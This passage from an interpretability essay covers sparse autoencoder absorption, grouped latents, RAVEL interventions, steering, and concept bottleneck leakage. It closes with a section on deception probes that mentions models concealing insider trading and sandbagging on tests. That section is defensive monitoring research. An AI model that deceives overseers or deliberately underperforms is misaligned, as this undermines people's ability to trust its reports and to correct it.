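They call this absorption, and prove that the sparsity penalty encourages it whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for whatever else is special about "short". Suppose the general latent has direction s and the specific latent has direction w + δs, where δ is between 0 and 1. For "short", the specific latent has an amount of 1 and the general latent has an amount of 1 − δ, for a total of 2 − δ. For other words that start with S, the general latent has an amount of 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the penalty is lowest at δ =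 1, where the general latent has an amount of 0 for "short".

This proof allows the specific direction to be longer than 1. If its length is fixed at 1, the total becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, going from 2 to √2 as it did for the red triangle.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained themselves on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. They distinguish it from ordinary splitting, in which several latents divide a category in an obvious way. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for capital L and small l. Splitting is less of a problem because the latents together still cover the category.

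The same could happen to colours. Since ripe tomatoes are always red, a latent for ripe tomatoes could absorb redness. The "red" latent would then be active on a brick but inactive on a tomato of the same shade. It would fail the invariance test for a property of colour, even if the network had a good colour subspace. So a latent may fail the test because of a fault in the dictionary rather than in the network.

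### Can a larger dictionary help?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of units that can't be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 latents, all for the same layer of GPT-2 small, by moving latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones.

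Some of the added latents improved the reconstruction. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which was therefore incomplete. Others mostly repeated information already in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers had to replace old latents with them instead of simply adding them. Some of these replacements closely resembled several latents of the smaller dictionary, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

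Leask and colleagues broke such latents into parts by training a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, on the 49,152 directions in one autoencoder's dictionary. It represented each latent with about four entries. The latent for Albert Einstein divided into entries for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's entries, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

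Many latents are therefore compounds, but their parts aren't quality dimensions or domains. Being a famous person involves many domains, and starting with E is a fact about the name, not the man. The parts explain only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions. The second autoencoder also favours frequent combinations, so its entries may be compounds too.

### What each design assumes

An encoder's formula limits where its latents can be active. In the common ReLU design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of the activation vector's numbers is above zero, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. This suits a category only if a flat boundary can separate it from everything else. JumpReLU adds a threshold to each latent, but the regions are of the same kind. In TopK, only the k latents with the highest values are active, which suits categories that lie in different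 directions from the origin and all need the same number of latents. Hindupur and colleagues use the term "duality" for this match between a design and the geometry it assumes.

They tested it on artificial clusters of points. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 score of 1 for a cluster far from the origin. For a cluster nearer the origin, which no flat boundary could separate from the rest, they scored no more than 0.5. A second test used five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained at least 80 per cent of a cluster's variation only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. No single k suits both a quality with one dimension and a domain with three.

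Hindupur and colleagues also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, that measures the distance from an activation vector to a set of learned prototypes. It gives the nearest few prototypes positive amounts that add up to 1. If only the nearest prototype is active, the prototypes' regions form a Voronoi tessellation, as in Gärdenfors's account of colour words. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2's activation vectors for pictures of ten classes, it had perfect latents for four classes, including French horns and tench, a type of fish.

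But the categories in all these tests, such as "tench" and "French horn", exclude one another, while "red" and "apple" often apply to the same thing. SpaDE's amounts must add up to 1 across the whole dictionary, so for a red apple it would have to divide them between "red" and "apple" or use a prototype for red apples. It has only one mixture, whereas a conceptual space would need one for each domain.

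### One mixture for each group

Fel and colleagues propose something closer to this. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2, with 8 active for each patch of a picture, and it captured over 88 per cent of the variation. Latents important for the same task tended to point in similar directions, and some pairs were nearly opposite, so the latents didn't look like a collection of independent directions. The activation vectors for the patches of one picture also formed a smooth, low-dimensional set, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position.

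Drawing on Gärdenfors, they suggest that an activation vector is a sum of mixtures, each from a different group of alternatives. With invented weights, a patch showing part of a rabbit might be

h = (0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox) + (0.9 brown + 0.1 white) + (0.7 fluffy + 0.3 smooth)

where each word stands for a vector. Inside each pair of brackets, the weights are never negative and add up to 1, which makes it a convex mixture. Fel and colleagues call the vectors being mixed archetypes. Mixtures of three animals fill a triangle, and mixtures of two colours fill a line segment. Adding every point of the triangle to every point of the segment gives a prism with six corners, one for each combination of animal and colour. Mathematicians call this a Minkowski sum, hence the name "Minkowski Representation Hypothesis".

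The idea fits how attention works. Attention is the operation that moves information between patches in a vision transformer, or between words in a language model, and it has several parts called heads. For a given patch:

1. Each head compares the patch with all the patches in the picture and gives each one a score.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It uses these weights to average a set of vectors, one computed from each patch. The average is a convex mixture.
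4. The layer applies a linear map to each head's mixture and adds up the results.

The output of attention is therefore always a sum of convex mixtures, one for each head, as Fel and colleagues prove. The proof doesn't show that the mixtures correspond to domains, because it doesn't require one head to mix animals and another to mix colours. The vectors a head averages also come from the picture itself, so the archetypes in the proof change from one picture to the next. And a transformer adds the output of attention to the vector it already had, then applies nonlinear steps.

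Fel and colleagues offer three observations as "compatible evidence, not proof". The first is that straight lines between two patches' vectors quickly leave the region where real activation vectors lie, while paths through neighbouring vectors stay close to it. This fits the hypothesis only if different patches use different groups, which the hypothesis allows, or if real vectors fill only part of the sum of convex sets. Otherwise the straight lines should stay inside the region, because a sum of convex sets is itself convex.

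The second observation is that mixtures of only 10 archetypes reconstructed the patches of a picture with less error than the autoencoder did. But the researchers fitted the archetypes to each picture separately, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all pictures. The method also used a single mixture, so its success doesn't show that there are several mixtures. The third observation bears more directly on whether there are several. After sorting, the archetypes fell into blocks whose members tended to be active together, as expected if there are separate groups. The autoencoder's latents showed no such blocks.

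If the hypothesis is right, it is a mistake to treat a latent as a direction in which a quality can increase without limit. A patch can't be more than wholly brown, so "brown" would be a point rather than a direction. Each corner of the prism is a combination such as "brown rabbit", so an ordinary dictionary with enough latents could lower its penalty by giving each corner its own latent.

The hypothesis also implies that we can't in general identify the groups from one layer's activation vectors. Fel and colleagues prove that the same set can be a Minkowski sum in more than one way. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three line segments. So the same activation vectors could come from two groups of three alternatives or from three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to determine which groups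 the model uses.

Even the right groups might not reveal the difference between properties and concepts. In their example, "rabbit" is an archetype in one group and "brown" is an archetype in another. The groups separate colours from animals, but "rabbit" is still a single archetype, like "brown", and isn't divided into shape, colour and texture.

### Latents in groups

Two studies from 2026 treat several latents together as one unit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoder designs on the 19th layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In the model's activation vectors, colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as the other dimension. The autoencoders split this surface and similar structures into many overlapping pieces, using far more latents than the structures had dimensions. Among the latents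 for calendar years, some responded to a decade and others to a last digit, so the latter were active for every tenth year.

Bhalla and colleagues then tried to reassemble the pieces by grouping latents that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This produced separate groups for colours, temperatures and political leanings, as well as one they hadn't looked for, about uncertainty in scientific measurements. In a test with three known structures, their method worked better than grouping latents with similar directions, which Engels and colleagues had done to find the weekday circle. But Bhalla and colleagues call their method a workaround, because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

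Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, build the groups into the autoencoder from the start. Each unit of its dictionary is a small subspace with several directions, and the autoencoder limits how many subspaces are active at once. An extra penalty discourages subspaces with more dimensions than necessary.

Single directions are an inefficient way to represent a multidimensional feature such as a circle. Suppose a sparse autoencoder must reconstruct every point on a circle of radius 1 with an error of at most 0.1, using only one active latent at a time. Each latent covers only the points close to its own direction, so the autoencoder needs 32 latents, or 315 for an error of at most 0.01. A single two-dimensional subspace covers the whole circle with no error. Dalili and Mahdavi prove more generally that the number of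 directions needed grows without limit as the permitted error shrinks, unless the number that can be active at once is at least the feature's dimension.

In Mistral 7B, they found that the largest contributions to the representation of months came from 12 latents of an ordinary autoencoder, but from 2 of their groups. One group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. In GPT-2, their method reduced absorption and predicted category membership better from a few numbers, but it reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) applies grouping to networks that handle more than one kind of data.

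A group of this kind is a better candidate for a domain than a single latent, because hue, brightness and saturation can share it. But the red triangle problem still applies, because when colour and shape vary together, one group containing both takes up one place instead of two. The penalty on extra dimensions may discourage such merging, but the penalty doesn't depend on whether the dimensions are integral. The ring of months can't show whether the groups mix domains, since it involves only one quality dimension.

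### Is a useful dictionary enough?

One might reply that a dictionary only has to be useful. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Bhalla and colleagues note that an autoencoder with a small reconstruction error must preserve the geometry of the activation vectors, even if it spreads that geometry over many latents. They also cite practical successes, including debugging deployed networks and finding candidate biomarkers in a network trained on epigenetic data.

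This is reasonable, and some tasks may be best served by a latent that crosses domains. In much of the world, a red-edged triangle is a warning sign, so a latent for red triangles could be more useful for studying a self-driving car than separate latents for red and triangular. Whether an ideal dictionary contains "red triangle" might therefore depend on its purpose.

But some uses do depend on the difference. Someone who wants to find every red thing, or every case of deceptive behaviour, needs a latent that activates on all of them. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption makes latents unreliable for this. The difference also matters when someone infers from a latent labelled "red" that the network represents red as a property, because the latent might be active only on red things and still depend on their shape.

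Researchers can check whether a latent responds to a property alone without having a perfect dictionary. Chanin and colleagues in effect did so for spelling by keeping the first letter the same and varying the word. For a "red" latent, researchers could use pictures of bricks, tomatoes and shirts in exactly the same shade and see whether the latent's activity changes. Changes would show that the latent responds to more than colour, but researchers would still need a probe or an intervention to find out whether the network's own code for colour does too.

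## What changes for probes and interventions?

A probe can detect "red" and "apple" equally well even if the network represents them in different ways. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the network's activations and see which of its answers change. If "red" is a property, replacing the part of the activation vector that carries it should change the network's answers about colour but not its answers about shape or taste. If "apple" is a concept, replacing the representation of an apple with that of a lemon should change all three answers together to a consistent set: yellow, oval and sour.

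### A test for each kind

These predictions suggest a procedure:

1. Choose the domains in advance, from evidence about people such as Garner's tests.
2. Make inputs that vary one domain and hold the others fixed, such as the same apple in ten colours.
3. Check which of these changes move the readout under test. A readout for "red" should respond only to colour, and one for "apple" to several domains.
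4. Find the subspace that seems to carry "red" or "apple", and replace its contents with those from another input.
5. Ask the network about every domain. Count how often the intended answer changes and how often the others do, and compare this with swaps of random subspaces of the same size.

Varying the inputs applies the invariance test to a readout. Swapping the subspace shows whether the network itself uses what the readout found.

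Side effects are easy to misread because a network may infer one quality from another. Suppose we swap green for red in a network's representation of an apple, and the network then describes the apple as sweeter. The swap may have disturbed the code for taste, or the two qualities may have separate codes and later layers may have inferred the taste from the colour. Reading the taste at the layer of the swap helps to distinguish these cases. If the swap adds Δ to the activation vector, a linear readout along the direction w changes by w · Δ. If this is zero and only the final answer changes, the later layers probably inferred the taste. We could also state the taste in the prompt so that the network doesn't need to infer it from the colour.

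Swapping the subspace for "apple" might change only the name of the fruit. In that case, the subspace would hold a label for the category, and the network would store the colour, shape and taste somewhere else.

### Moving Paris to Japan

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the closest existing test of this kind. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with four to six attributes. A city's attributes are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

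To test a candidate subspace for "country", Huang and colleagues give the language model Llama 2 7B a prompt that asks which country Paris is in. While the model processes the prompt, they replace the values in the subspace with those from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from France to Japan. They then make the same swap in a prompt that asks what language people in Paris speak. The answer should still be French.

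The cause score is the percentage of swaps that change the targeted attribute to its new value. The isolation score is the percentage that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over all the other attributes. The overall score is the average of the two. Swapping the entire vector gives an overall score of only about 40, because it changes the other attributes too.

| Method | What it swaps | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
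| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole vector | Everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of large variation that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Directions from which linear probes read the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Single units, chosen by training on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
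| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A subspace trained on swaps | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, but also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

High probe accuracy can be weak evidence that a model represents an attribute separately. When the prompts were new but the entities had appeared in training, linear probes had an accuracy of about 1.00 on every attribute, from a city's longitude to an object's texture, but swapping the subspace found with probes scored only about 50. A probe trained on Paris can learn to recognise Paris and give its longitude, whether or not the vector has a separate code for longitude. With new entities, accuracy fell to 0.13 for longitude and 0.49 for the colour of objects, but was still 0.96 for continents.

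The score also involves a trade-off between changing the target attribute and leaving the others alone. On new prompts, ordinary DAS changed a city's country 89 per cent of the time but left the other attributes alone only 18 per cent of the time. Multi-task DAS scored about 71 per cent on both.

### Attributes are not domains

A city's country is a fact about the city, unlike "red", which is a region in a domain of qualities. Some of these facts also depend on one another, since a city's country usually determines its continent. If an intervention made a model place Paris in Japan, the model would have to keep Paris in Europe to get a perfect isolation score. That would represent geography less accurately than changing the continent too.

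Huang and colleagues found it especially hard to separate latitude from longitude and country from language. Both pairs lower the isolation score. Latitude and longitude are integral by Gärdenfors's verbal criterion, so he would expect them to share a subspace, whereas country and language are merely correlated. A benchmark for domains would leave the latitude-longitude pair out of the isolation score and keep the country-language pair.

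The physical objects are a better fit because their attributes are colour, size, texture and biological category. Colour is a domain, and a category such as "animal" or "plant" is closer to a concept, so we can compare the two. Ordinary DAS is the fairer method for comparing them because its training doesn't discourage side effects. On new prompts, attempts to swap the category succeeded 76 per cent of the time and left the other attributes unchanged 71 per cent of the time. For colour, the figures were 68 and 72 per cent.

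Intervening on the category caused hardly more side effects than intervening on the colour. This is only weak evidence against a difference in kind between properties and concepts, because knowing that something is a plant reveals little about its colour or size, and DAS may have found only a label for the category. Swapping "apple" for "lemon" would be a stronger test.

### Higher scores, weaker evidence?

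Later methods do better on RAVEL. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and chooses the words and the subspace to swap. On Llama 3 8B it averaged 84.7, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS. For physical objects, it changed the targeted attribute 92.7 per cent of the time and left the others unchanged 97.2 per cent of the time.

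*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, includes three of the city attributes. Of the methods it originally tested, DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than single units. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that nonlinear versions of DAS then raised the average score for "country" on Llama 3.1 8B from 58 to 70. A newer method in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scores lower than DAS in all six comparisons, but higher than the other published methods in all but one.

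A higher score doesn't always mean a better account of the network. Sun and colleagues warn that a powerful search may add information to a network instead of finding what is already there, and they restricted their method to reduce this risk. Arad and colleagues add that nonlinear methods can find variables that the model doesn't contain. If such a method found a colour subspace, the result might show only that a colour subspace is possible.

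Small differences in scores can also be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran a version of RAVEL five times on the same autoencoder, using the one in *SAEBench* (2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders. The overall score hardly changed, but the cause score varied enough that a difference of less than about 0.075 between two single runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, would not mean much.

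### Detecting is easier than steering

To steer a model, researchers change its activation vectors, usually by adding a fixed vector, so that it writes about something such as the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for steering with methods for detection. It used 500 descriptions for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, taken from the labels of sparse autoencoder latents. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the described content above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

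For steering, a language model rated each output from 0 to 2 on whether it included the content, followed the instruction and was fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained to detect and steer together) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
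| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. Geometry may explain part of the gap. In the two-unit network, h₁ is redness plus roundness and h₂ is roundness alone. A probe reads redness along (1, −1), but redness varies along (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to the activation vector therefore raises redness by 2 but also lowers roundness by 1.

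The difference of means avoids this problem if the examples are well chosen. It subtracts the average vector for things that aren't red from the average for things that are. If the two groups are equally round on average, the result lies along (1, 0). If most of the red things are apples, the result also includes some roundness. So varying one domain at a time also produces better steering vectors.

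The steering scores can't show whether a vector affects one domain or several. The ratings for fluency and instructions detect general damage, but a vector for "red" that also made everything round might still get full marks.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that Wu and colleagues underrated sparse autoencoders by relying on poor labels. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to tags, such as "baseball", that people had given to Stack Exchange posts. With these labels, the latents steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but not as well as prompting. Latents chosen only because they matched a tag steered about as well as those also selected for their effect on the output. But tags like "baseball" name topics, so this result doesn't show whether steering with a latent for "red" would leave shape unchanged.

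### Explanations built from named variables

Researchers were trying to explain networks in everyday terms well before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors. Researchers can use them to test, for example, whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras. They train a linear probe for stripes, then check whether moving the network's activations slightly in the probe's direction raises the "zebra" score.

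This step can mix domains in the same way as steering with a probe. Suppose the two-unit network scores "ball" by roundness alone, which is h₂. A small step in the probe's direction for redness, (1, −1), lowers h₂. In the test, redness would appear to count against being a ball, even though the score doesn't depend on redness.

Concept bottleneck models build the named variables into the network. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes two parts, one that predicts values for the variables from the input and another that predicts the final label from those values. If the model gets a variable wrong, a person can correct it and see how the label changes.

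A variable can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to tell apples from tomatoes using only "red" and "round". A red apple and a tomato are both red and round, but the model could still separate them by giving apples a redness of 0.98 and tomatoes 0.93, with the boundary at 0.95. "Red" would then also carry information about texture or taste. If a person corrected a tomato's redness to 1, the model would call it an apple.

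High accuracy doesn't show that a model's variables represent the concepts they are named after. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers a bottleneck whose variables are meaningless random directions. If a linear rule can separate the classes in an image code with d dimensions, a linear rule can very probably still separate them after the bottleneck, as long as there are enough random variables relative to d. So a model could have a sensible name on every variable and still classify well for reasons unrelated to those names.

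One remedy is to round each variable to yes or no, which would remove the gap between 0.98 and 0.93, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains even then. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a principle from information theory that requires a representation to hold all the information about its variable and nothing else. *Concept Flow Models* arranges the decisions in a tree, with a few variables at each branch. For a tree with m branching points, it would take about m times as many random variables to work as well.

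*Measuring What Matters* (2026) uses two measures of leakage. One is the information a predicted variable carries about the final label beyond what its true value carries. The other is the extra information two predicted variables carry about each other, compared with their true values. Subtracting the information in the true values matters for concepts because the colour and sweetness of fruit really are correlated, and only the excess is a fault. RAVEL's isolation score would be fairer with a similar correction.

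A low leakage score can also be misleading. One of the four designs in *Measuring What Matters* scored almost zero on both measures, but only because it predicted the label from the image instead of from its named variables. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that several models include such a bypass deliberately, and that restricting them to the named variables can make them much less accurate. The variables chosen in advance may not cover everything the task needs.

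### Can one direction stand for deception?

Safety researchers would like a probe that warns them when a model is deceiving someone. Deception isn't a single quality, however. A liar believes that a statement is false, aims to mislead, and asserts the statement in earnest. These may not be domains in Gärdenfors's sense, but they can vary separately:

| | Believes it false | Aims to mislead | Asserts it in earnest |
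| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest statement | No | No | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False line in a novel | Yes | No | No |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | Yes |

(For a language model, "believes" and "aims" can just mean that its activation vectors encode the statement as false, or encode a plan to mislead.)

A single direction could still detect deception. If a network encodes the three variables linearly, a probe can add them up, counting each "yes" as 1. The lie scores 3 and the misleading truth scores 2, while the honest statement and the line in the novel each score 1, so a threshold of 1.5 picks out the two deceptive cases.

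Training on ordinary data may not produce this probe. If the examples are all lies or honest statements, belief and intent always change together, and assertion never changes. A probe that reads only belief will classify these examples perfectly, but it will wrongly flag the novel and miss the misleading truth.

A probe that works on new topics may still not have learned the concept it was meant to detect. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model's lies about geography, and when tested on science and history, it perfectly separated lies from honest answers. But the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. A stricter test would change the form of the deception as well as the topic.

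Probes do less well when the form changes. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who trained probes on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and on role-playing. The researchers then tested the probes on more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a test (sandbagging). The probes performed well in several of these settings, but the researchers cautioned that the probes were not yet robust.

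*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes. The wording of the system prompt, which tells a model how to behave, explained 71 per cent of the variation in how well they worked. Using the single best probe for all kinds of deception raised the detection score by only 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best probe for each kind, with hindsight, raised it by 0.108. We would expect this if different probes pick up different parts of deception.

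Activations may contain a more general signal of deception than ordinary probes find. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, broke the activation vectors of Llama 3.1 8B into their main directions of variation. They used a language model to rate whether the contrast between the texts at the two ends of each direction concerned deception, then trained probes on only the highest-rated directions. On reports about insider trading, these probes closed 78 per cent of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test setting, but on sandbagging they closed only 25 per cent. The directions that ordinary probes relied on most seemed to encode superficial features of the training texts.

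One can reply that a detector doesn't need to capture the whole concept. A fruit-sorting machine can find apples by shape if nothing else on the belt has that shape. Likewise, a deception probe can be useful if what it detects reliably accompanies deception in the setting where people use it. Organisations that know which kind of deception they fear can choose a probe for it, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* recommends.

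This is a good defence of probes as alarms, provided that people test them in the setting where they will rely on them, but it doesn't extend to interventions. If a probe detects only whether the model treats a statement as true, removing the probe's direction might make the model worse at telling true statements from false ones and leave any intention to mislead untouched. Researchers could test this by putting the same false sentence in a novel and in a sales pitch, swapping the activations in the candidate subspace between the two, and checking separately what the model treats as true and what it tries to make the reader believe.
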